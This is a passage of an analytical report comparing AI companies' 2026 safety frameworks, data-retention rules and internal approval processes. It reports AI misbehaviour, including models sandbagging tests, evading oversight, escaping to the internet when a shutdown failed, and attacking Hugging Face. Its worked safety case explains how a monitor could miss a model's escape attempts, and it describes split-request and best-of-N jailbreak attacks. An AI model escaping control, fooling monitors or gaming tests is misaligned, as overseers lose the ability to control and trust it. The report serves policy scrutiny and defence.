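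The timing also invites suspicion. The essay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Anthropic would also have an interest in helping to write regulation if it expected any, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

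None of this shows that Anthropic was insincere. Shares can rise in a day for many reasons, and a company that only wanted a higher share price would be unlikely to announce that its products will be late. Some of Amodei's proposals would also be strange for a company seeking lenient rules, since he would let states impose stricter laws than the federal one and give companies no immunity for complying with it. But the rise in the share price suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the business much, which makes it harder to count the six weeks as a large sacrifice.

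### OpenAI's proposal on the same day

*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, was also published on 30 November. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. OpenAI said its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

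Amodei's waiting period would slow the use of new models in research, while OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable the models become. OpenAI suggested measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The formula is exp(−average of ln *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each correct next word (or piece of a word). If *p* is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores are better, so a limit would forbid companies to go below a certain score.

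A numerical limit is easier to check than an argument about safety, but it has other problems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. They thought this would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing down, partly because companies could game it. For example, an extremely capable model could give the letter Z almost no chance of appearing, which would make its perplexity on ordinary text much worse while barely changing its useful abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and had listed difficulties himself, including that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. A company could stay within the limit and still make its models much better through reinforcement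 learning.

OpenAI said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it did not say where that limit should be. This standard was already awkward for OpenAI, since Astra's reasoning had proved harder to monitor than the previous model's. OpenAI also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Under Amodei's outline, embedded evaluators and government agencies would check compliance and deal with violations, but they could not do this across the industry until Congress passed a law.

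## Preparation at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind and Meta, like OpenAI, still tie their safeguards to thresholds of dangerous ability. Both companies rewrote their frameworks in April 2026. Google mostly added protections. Meta made its rules easier to trigger but weakened its promise to stop. Microsoft has a similar framework, but its newest document is a draft code on how its models should behave.

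### Google's thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, has two kinds of threshold. At a critical capability level, a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. Tracked capability levels, new in this version, are lower thresholds at which the harm could be significant but not severe.

| What the model can do | Level | Security Google recommends |
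|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Critical | Level 2+ |
| Help the same people cause significant but not severe harm | Tracked | No set level |
| Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | Critical | Level 2+ |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm | Critical (exploratory) | Level 2+ |
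| Understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | Tracked | No set level |
| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Critical | Level 3 |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Critical | Level 4, if the whole industry adopts it |

The numbers refer to RAND's security scale. Google defined level 2+ itself by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's level 2.

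Google runs "early warning evaluations", tests built around particular threats, to find out how close a model is to these levels. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power, because outsiders may get more out of it than a plain test would show. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, in case a model crosses that level before the next full assessment.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess the danger and write a response plan. Most plans call for safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may adjust the alert threshold instead. This makes sense if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets Google respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it.

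### What Google requires at a critical level

Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and "the appropriate governance function" must agree. Google itself judges whether the risk is acceptable. For misuse, it may consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then add little risk. Anthropic needs approval from its board and trustees to rely mainly on this comparison with a rival, whereas Google does not name the body that would decide.

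The security levels are only recommendations. Google may accept weaker security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Two companies with such a clause could each justify weak security by pointing to the other.

Google's safeguards against misuse apply only to releases outside the company. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. The rules on AI research and loss of control also cover high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. But the framework's only firm deadline for a full assessment is a model's first external release. Google tests earlier versions "as appropriate", so a model could begin high-risk internal work before anyone has established that it has reached a threshold.

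According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online analysis, the tracked levels and the stronger security standard improved the framework, but Google still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The analysis also calls the new governance section thin, which is fair, since the section is a single paragraph that names no committee or officer. Google issued no press release for this version, but Google DeepMind (2025) added a passage about the tracked levels to its post on the previous version.

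Google's commitment to review the framework at least once a year is its easiest rule to check. It has published a new version at least every nine months since the first in May 2024. Google also "aims" to tell governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk where sharing the information would help, but does not commit to it.

### How Google prepared Gemini 4

Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's earlier models, reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google kept its safeguards active, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

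Google released the next generation in two steps. On 30 September 2026 it gave only a restricted group access to Gemini 4 Argon, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The framework allows Google to give a model to a few trusted testers without a full assessment if it judges the risk acceptable, so a restricted release can come before the main safety decision. Outsiders would need to know what Google learned or fixed in those 13 days to judge how much the restricted release helped.

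Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers every area in which the framework sets critical levels, and the new tracked levels. Outside testers examined the model's abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google also considered whether Argon recognised the weapons tests or deliberately did badly on them, the problem that had made some of OpenAI's results for Astra hard to interpret.

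In October, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. It reported that AI was automating some parts of the work but that people remained involved. In late November, the company announced a large advance through self-improvement. This could be consistent with the October finding, since the announcement came weeks later and concerned only one family of models. But Google's threshold depends on whether AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the framework lets staff use the company's own rate of progress as evidence. The next assessment should therefore explain how the November advance compares with the October finding. If Google decides that a model has crossed the threshold, the recommended security rises to level 3.

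### Meta's tests and their numbers

Meta published the second version of its framework in April. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as "significantly updated and more rigorous".

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes. Staff work out how each could come about and test whether a model would "substantially contribute" to it. Before any safeguards, they rate the model in one of three bands:

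- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any of these threats.
- **High:** releasing the model could substantially contribute to one.
- **Critical:** merely continuing to develop the model could do so, or releasing it would make an otherwise impossible attack possible and Meta could not reduce that risk in the planned form of release.

Meta uses a numerical threshold to decide when a model needs more demanding hacking tests. Staff first set the model simple challenges, such as breaking into one poorly defended machine. If it scores at least 75% in any category, with ten attempts allowed at each challenge, they test it on realistic attacks on whole networks or large bodies of code. Until staff finish those tests, Meta treats the model as high risk and will not release it in the planned form.

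This first test is more sensitive than its 75% threshold makes it seem. If a model solves a challenge with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%. A model that usually fails can therefore trigger the harder tests, which is useful in an early alarm.

Meta's example for biological weapons is much weaker. It uses BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop such weapons. To pass, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical jailbreak attacks. Astra did far better in OpenAI's own biology tests, though those tests were different. The 40% threshold is also hard to reconcile with Meta's demand for "strong additional evidence" that a high-risk model's safeguards withstand attack. Meta describes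 the figures as illustrative and may raise them for more capable models.

Meta keeps some of its safety tests away from the teams that train its models. Otherwise those teams might, even unintentionally, train a model to do well on the tests without making it safer.

### Meta's softened promise to stop

In its first framework, as quoted by METR, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical level and the company could not mitigate the risk. The second version omits those words from the corresponding sentence, and the summary of required measures for critical models now reads "Develop with Mitigations".

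Meta has not removed the condition altogether. Elsewhere in the framework, it promises to continue developing such a model only if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. But the summary requires only "acceptable levels" of risk, which is looser, and it requires Meta to protect a critical model's weights only as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The summary does not add this qualification for models rated merely high, which is odd, since theft of a critical model would do more damage.

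The framework also seems to contradict itself on whether development could continue. Meta writes that security strict enough for a critical model would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development". If so, a company that followed the rule would have to stop development in practice, and the old wording was clearer.

Other changes made the framework stricter. The first version covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that made an attack much easier might not have counted if the attack could be carried out without it. Now a substantial contribution is enough for a high rating. Meta also added loss of control, which it divides into losing the ability to judge a model before release and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards.

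### What Meta did for the Muse models

Meta tested Muse Spark, which it released in April, both before and after adding safeguards. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's assistant. That judgment covers only this use, and Meta's framework calls for an updated report if the company releases a model with fewer restrictions, for instance by publishing its weights.

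Meta then built Muse Spark Contemplating, in which several AI agents work together on hard problems. More agents and more reasoning time could have made the system more dangerous even with the same underlying model. After further tests, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* put the system at the same risk thresholds as Muse Spark.

In July, Muse Spark 1.1 reached the high threshold before safeguards were applied, though not for loss of control, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every area, and released the model. By its own account, Meta followed its rule. It also published a report for each of these three systems, as it had promised.

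Meta's tests are evidence that the risk of losing control of Muse Spark was low, but Meta went too far in writing that they "confirm" the model lacks the autonomy needed to be hard to control. One of the threats in Meta's own framework is that tests may fail to predict what a model does after release, and Meta describes this whole area of threat modelling as nascent.

Meta has set no deadline for some of its other promises. It will publish a model spec, a description of how it wants each frontier model to behave, and then report how well its models follow the spec. It is also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework.

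Fortune (2026) reports that Meta also calls Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which each generation validates the last before the company trains larger models. This could serve as a safety rule if Meta had to resolve the problems found in one generation before training the next. But Meta presented the ladder alongside improvements in efficiency and training, and it named no safety result that would stop it from training a larger model.

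### Microsoft's framework and draft code

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk in three areas: weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. It defines the thresholds in words rather than scores. For example, a model is high risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with a scientific education who wants to make a known biological weapon, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill. METR counts Microsoft among the companies with conditions for halting both release and development. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* also describes a central process for checking that staff have addressed the risks before release.

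The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, covers the conduct of Microsoft's own models, so no threshold triggers it. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

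The ranking settles conflicts in advance. Suppose an agent can finish a job only by using a password it has no permission to use. Under the code, it should stop, even if the user would be pleased with the result. OpenAI's models faced a similar choice when they attacked Hugging Face.

However, a company can only train a model to behave as it "must" and measure how often it does; it cannot guarantee the behaviour. Microsoft could measure this with a cheating test like the one OpenAI gave Astra. To turn the principle into a rule for itself, Microsoft would also have to say what failure rate would prevent a release.

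Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it can't be judged by how a model trained on it behaves. The company intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, but that goal is loosely defined. Outsiders could check whether Microsoft had met it if the company published the revision, named the first model trained under it and reported how often that model broke the code. Meta has already promised to publish such results for its own model spec.

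### xAI, Amazon and Chinese developers

xAI and Amazon have both published comparable frameworks. xAI relies more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most companies, which should make its framework easier to check. But it introduces them as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", as METR quotes, so it could ignore them without breaking its word. For an actual model, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes safeguards that make the model refuse requests likely to help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

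Amazon sets critical thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a model crosses one, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". This commits the team to act but doesn't specify which safeguards are appropriate.

No Chinese developer was on METR's December 2025 list of companies with published frameworks, not even Zhipu.ai, which had promised one in Seoul.

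## Privacy and effects on society in plans for future models

The thresholds in company frameworks mostly concern weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Companies also promise to protect privacy and limit harm to society, but they rarely name a level of harm in either area that would change what they do with a new model. Google has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. Anthropic has had a data rule since June 2026 that applies only to its most capable models, but the rule reduces privacy by requiring business customers to let Anthropic store their conversations so that it can look for misuse.

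### Zero data retention

AI companies usually store what people type and what the model answers. Anthropic keeps consumers' chats for five years if users allow training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, under which the company discards prompts and answers after processing them.

Banks, hospitals and law firms value zero data retention (ZDR) because records that an AI company never stores cannot be stolen from it or handed over on demand. In 2025 a court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including ones users had deleted. The digital rights group EFF objected that the court had disregarded the privacy of millions of people. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had not stored their data.

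Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results for customers with this arrangement, and it may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which American law requires it to report.

### An attack in harmless-looking parts

Under ZDR, classifiers still check each request as it arrives. They cannot compare it with last week's requests, because nobody kept them.

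Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In a fuller version of that example, someone asks on Monday about a weakness in the software that a certain company uses. Administrators routinely ask such questions because they have to fix the weaknesses. On Tuesday the same person asks about remote access to a server, and on Thursday which security tools would detect it, which a defender might also want to know. Checked one at a time, none of these questions gives a classifier good reason to block it, but together they look like preparation for a break-in.

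Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Even if each variation had only a 0.5% chance of success, 300 independent tries would have about a 78% chance of at least one success. This is a weaker argument for storing conversations than the split attack, since Anthropic already keeps classifier results under ZDR and could notice a customer whose requests it had blocked 200 times. The split attack is harder to catch because the classifiers may not flag any of its parts.

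*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report. The operation was against roughly 50 organisations, and in it an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. All the cases in that report involved Anthropic's less capable models, which are exempt from its retention rule. The rule covers only its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, on which Anthropic (2026) found no malicious activity. Their safeguards may have deterred attackers, or attackers may have preferred models that were easier to misuse.

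### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's February goal on data retention was to find better principles for deciding which customers could have zero data retention (ZDR), and to keep such use safe as models improved. Staff finished the internal report on 29 March, but the company set no further goal. On 5 May, Anthropic wrote that it was instead undertaking "a major project" on retention for certain future models and would explain its thinking publicly.

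The project produced a rule five weeks later. From 9 June, Anthropic required all prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. Anthropic was right that it did not need another deadline, probably because the launch of the models served as one. But customers would have learned more from a public goal than they did from a note about a major project.

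By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

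The rule is tied to capability more directly than almost any other privacy measure. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists each model under the rule and the date it was designated. Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Outsiders can check the list but not the reasoning behind it, because Anthropic defines a covered model only as "a substantial step up from prior generations" that would be more dangerous if misused.

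Many customers were unhappy with the data retention requirement. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned businesses that it overrode their existing zero-retention agreements. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the change, Reuters reported, citing The Verge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because running them would have exposed the questions. Customers who kept zero retention could not use the new models. Amazon's cloud service blocks requests from a zero-retention account to a model that requires storage, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

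Anthropic had expected this. Its August Risk Report said that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but that storage was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". The report also said that criminals had used stolen accounts or access keys to attack Anthropic's own customers. The rule therefore also protects some of the customers whose privacy it reduces. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) found this second reason more grounded than the first.

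### Leaving the logs with the customer

On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. At the start of September, Anthropic announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Anthropic's system entered public beta in November.

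| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who can read them later | Who hears about a suspicious pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero data retention | Nowhere, once processed | Nobody | Nobody, since only single requests are checked |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Automated systems, and approved reviewers if something is flagged | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | In the customer's own cloud account | The customer and automated systems | The customer |
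| Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | The customer and automated systems | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only the category and severity |

The designs differ most in who gets the alert. Anthropic sends it to the customer's security team, which is sensible if a thief has taken over an employee's account or an agent has started breaking into databases on its own. It is much less useful if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic's usage rules and real-time classifiers still apply, and only eligible organisations can join, which should keep out many criminals. In theory, OpenAI's design handles a malicious customer better, because OpenAI receives a signal it can act on. But OpenAI may have to cut off a customer over a conversation that OpenAI's staff cannot read unless the customer chooses to share it.

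*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise that employees cannot see the data does not cover the company's systems, since software has to unlock the text to scan it. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit, defined what its system would count as unsafe, or addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company. OpenAI planned to publish a technical paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that such details matter particularly to European customers, because storage by the provider is awkward to approve under the EU's data protection law.

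Anthropic's retreat also raises a question about its earlier claim that storage was essential. Only weeks after making that claim, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ordinary ZDR until the new system was ready. The exception covered only customers' own internal applications, where the risk is probably lower. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and earned most of its revenue from businesses, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes. Since Anthropic could suspend the safeguard for its most valuable customers, either the safeguard was less essential than the company had said or the company gave in to commercial pressure. Smaller customers without an enterprise contract remained under the June rule.

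### Identity checks for hacking tools

Companies can also check people before giving them access. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially against hacking and biological misuse, and is on general sale. Only approved partners can use Mythos. OpenAI similarly gave vetted defenders access to Astra's advanced hacking functions in stages. Both companies apply these checks because of what a new model can do, and the checks keep some abilities from most users.

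Checks like these reduce users' privacy, because a company has to learn who its users are and what they intend to do. A bank's security department can easily provide this information, but an independent researcher who looks for software flaws under a pseudonym may have good reasons not to reveal their identity. That researcher could lose access to tools that better-connected defenders have.

Vetting does not replace monitoring either. A company may correctly vet an honest engineer and not know that a thief is later using the engineer's account. Extra login security, which OpenAI requires of its vetted defenders, makes this less likely. If a thief does get in, a change in how the account is used may be the only sign, and someone has to keep enough of the account's history to notice it.

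### Persuasion and elections

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangers, alongside hacking, and in 2024 the company rated its GPT-4o model "medium" for persuasion. The second version, from April 2025, dropped it. That version requires a tracked danger to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm to be either instantaneous or irremediable. A slow change in what voters believe does not fit these criteria well. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still does not list persuasion as a tracked category.

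EU rules then required OpenAI to consider the subject again. The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that companies following it must assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies, therefore covers manipulation and mentions election interference. But while OpenAI sets out three tiers of ability, with examples, for each of the other risks, it gives none for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory".

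OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it reviews the tiers to decide whether a model's risk does. The document covers manipulation because of the EU but sets no tiers for it, so it is hard to see what result would stop OpenAI from deploying a model.

OpenAI replies that many of these risks "are best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing the model beforehand. This argument has considerable merit. A model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen depends mostly on the model itself, but its effect on an election also depends on how many accounts an operator controls, what voters already believe and whether anyone exposes the campaign. A laboratory study in which volunteers argue with a chatbot for ten minutes captures almost none of these other factors.

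But companies can test for persuasiveness in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o and Google did for Gemini 4 Argon. Such tests may predict real influence poorly, but they could still show that a new model is much more persuasive than the last one, which would be a reason to release it more cautiously. The reply also doesn't explain why monitoring has no thresholds. A company could, for instance, promise to restrict a feature within a week of finding more than a set number of influence operations using it.

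Relying on monitoring also raises the problem of stored data again. Someone running a manipulation campaign through a model may ask for a thousand posts that are each harmless on their own, so that only the pattern across them reveals the campaign. If OpenAI will not test for manipulation in advance, it needs a way to detect such patterns among customers whose conversations it has promised not to keep. Private Safety Processing might provide one, though OpenAI has mainly illustrated it with cyberattacks.

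### Young users

Companies do test how safely each new model responds to young people. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a section on how safely the model answers users under 18 and another on simulated mental health conversations. The results come out with the model. However, neither subject is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework, so a poor score would not trigger that framework's requirements. OpenAI's leaders could still delay a model because of a poor score, but they have not said in the framework what score would make them do so.

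Most other preparation concerns the product. OpenAI (2025) described parental controls and other measures for young people and their families. It promised to update the document "as AI capabilities continue to advance", but set no date or capability level for doing so.

Protecting children also conflicts with privacy. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) acknowledged that some of OpenAI's principles conflicted. OpenAI would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, treat people as under 18 when in doubt, and in some cases ask for identification. Adults would lose some privacy so that teenagers get a safer product. Altman considered this tradeoff worthwhile, and many parents would probably agree, but OpenAI could have made the same decision about any model.

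### Jobs

AI companies discuss job losses more than any other effect on society, but this is also the effect they connect least to particular models. In October 2025 Anthropic published policy ideas grouped by how severely AI might disrupt work. It suggested retraining grants in almost any scenario, and for more disruptive ones it discussed taxing AI computing and setting up national investment funds to share AI's profits. Governments would have to carry out nearly all of these policies. The scenarios depend on what happens in the economy, so no test of a new model would show which one had begun. None of them would require Anthropic to delay a release.

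The risk documents leave out job losses almost by definition. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts a risk as severe if, for example, a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If a model put 100,000 people out of work over two years, their lost wages could exceed $1 billion, but not from a single incident. Anthropic's safety roadmap has no goal for jobs either, and it has had none for privacy since the company closed its data retention goal in May.

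Google has set a critical level for automating the work of its own AI teams. Its purpose is to guard against dangerously fast AI development, but it shows that companies can set thresholds for replacing workers. A company could use the same kind of test for bookkeeping or customer service. If a model scored high, the company could publish the results and give governments 90 days' notice before release.

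A model that can do a bookkeeper's tasks may not put any bookkeepers out of work, since that depends on prices, regulation and employers' decisions. It is also far from obvious that a private company should hold back a useful and otherwise safe product to protect jobs, and many would rather leave that choice to elected governments. Giving notice would allow workers and officials some time to prepare without requiring the company to make that choice.

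## Who decides inside a company, and on what evidence

Most promises about dangerous models depend on a judgment by someone inside the company, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether a safeguard works well enough. At OpenAI, the chief executive can overrule the internal group that advises on safety, but guidelines from September 2026 would let any of three other executives stop a training run. At Anthropic, a designated officer must approve deployments, and a few decisions also need the board and a separate body of trustees.

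### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model as High if it could help a beginner make a known biological weapon. When a model might have reached that level, staff write a Capabilities Report on whether it has and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads both reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to deploy the model, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

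OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendation, so the group can object to a release but cannot prevent it. Under OpenAI's framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. This arrangement makes clear who is responsible, but it leaves the decision with someone who also has to worry about revenue and competitors. The board can correct a bad decision only if it hears about the problem, and it probably gets most of its information from the executives it oversees.

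On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed stronger checks on training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account on a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. After the training team makes its safety case, another member of staff looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately in a "dissent report", to which the team must respond. The case then goes to the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

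The veto gives the head of safety much more power than an adviser has, because it works even if everyone else disagrees. The dissent report may matter just as much, because executives can easily miss a weak point in a long technical argument, and the guidelines give someone the job of finding it. But the vetoes apply to training runs, and all three executives presumably work for the same chief executive. OpenAI also described these rules as early guidelines that it was still putting into practice and expected to change.

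The guidelines make the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI would consider this in performance reviews. That gives managers a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also tempt them to play down an incident. It therefore helps that the guidelines give the board committee access to the safety cases, and auditors enough access to check them.

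### How Anthropic approves a model

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must approve decisions to deploy new models. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The chief executive can also hold a model back, as Amodei did when he announced the delay in November.

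The board and the Trust have a veto only when Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by comparison with its rivals. Otherwise they have less direct influence, such as the Trust's power to ask for an outside review.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to a release | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
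| Who else can stop work | Any of three executives, for a training run (September guidelines) | The board or the Trust, if a Risk Report relies mainly on comparison with rivals |
| Who can change the decision or the rules | The board can reverse a decision | The board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust |
| What staff see | Progress reports on serious incidents and, on request, the original records (September guidelines) | At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report |
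| What the public sees | System cards and, under the guidelines, the findings of incident investigations | Risk Reports with some material removed |

On paper, Anthropic's officer has more power over a release than OpenAI's advisory group, whose advice the chief executive can reject. But one officer is easier to pressure than a group, and Anthropic's policy does not set a level of danger at which the officer has to refuse a release.

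Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a stricter recommendation for the whole industry. It says that once AI can automate research, a company will probably need controls that prevent even its chief executive from bypassing the rules on internal use. Anthropic declared in November that this threshold had been met, but it has not committed to following the recommendation unilaterally.

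Anthropic may also let staff use a new model temporarily before completing an alignment audit, which checks for harmful tendencies. One practical reason is that real work can bring out behaviour that tests miss. But a model with a hidden problem could be working on the company's code before anyone finds the problem. Amodei's proposed law looks stricter, because in the passage that Lifland quotes, the risk assessment due at the start of internal deployment has to cover alignment. Whether temporary use would break such a law depends on how thorough that first assessment would have to be.

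### What a safety case looks like

OpenAI wants the documents behind these decisions to become safety cases, and Anthropic's "strong arguments" are a looser version of the same idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument that a model is safe on an isolated network is weak evidence that it will be safe once 2,000 employees give it access to their email.

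In an invented example, a company claims that during its next training run, the model will not damage any computer system outside the company. Its argument has three steps.

| Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no route to the internet. | Testers spent two weeks trying to get out. They found three holes and closed them. | The new model may be better at finding holes than the testers were. |
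| If it found a route, a monitor would notice. | The monitor caught all 300 escape attempts that staff planted. | The model's own attempts may look different. |
| Staff would then stop the run in time. | In 20 drills, staff stopped the run within ten minutes of the alarm. | The drills took place in working hours, and ten minutes may be too long. |

The company needs only one of the first two steps to work, provided that the third works whenever the second does. But one cause could defeat both, because a model clever enough to find a hole that the testers missed may also be clever enough to hide what it is doing from the monitor.

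A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the monitor missed 1% of attempts, it would have about a 5% chance of catching all 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). So even if the planted attempts were perfectly realistic, the test could rule out only miss rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, *n* independent tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* at the same confidence level. To show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion attempts, a company would need about three billion tests without a failure.

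Aviation engineers can make claims of that kind partly because they know how often each part fails and can calculate the risk for the whole aircraft. Nobody can calculate risk this way for a large AI model. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" will make it hard for them to be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Evidence about one generation may therefore not apply to the next.

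OpenAI's incident in September shows how such an argument can fail. Of the three steps, only the second, the alarm, worked. The model reached the internet, and the automatic shutdown failed. Someone writing a good dissent report might have asked what would happen if the shutdown failed, and the company could have run a drill to find out.

Companies also increasingly use AI to produce and check the evidence. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while also being good at deception. It recommends that companies in that situation examine whether the models could have manipulated the evidence.

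### OpenAI's guidelines for training

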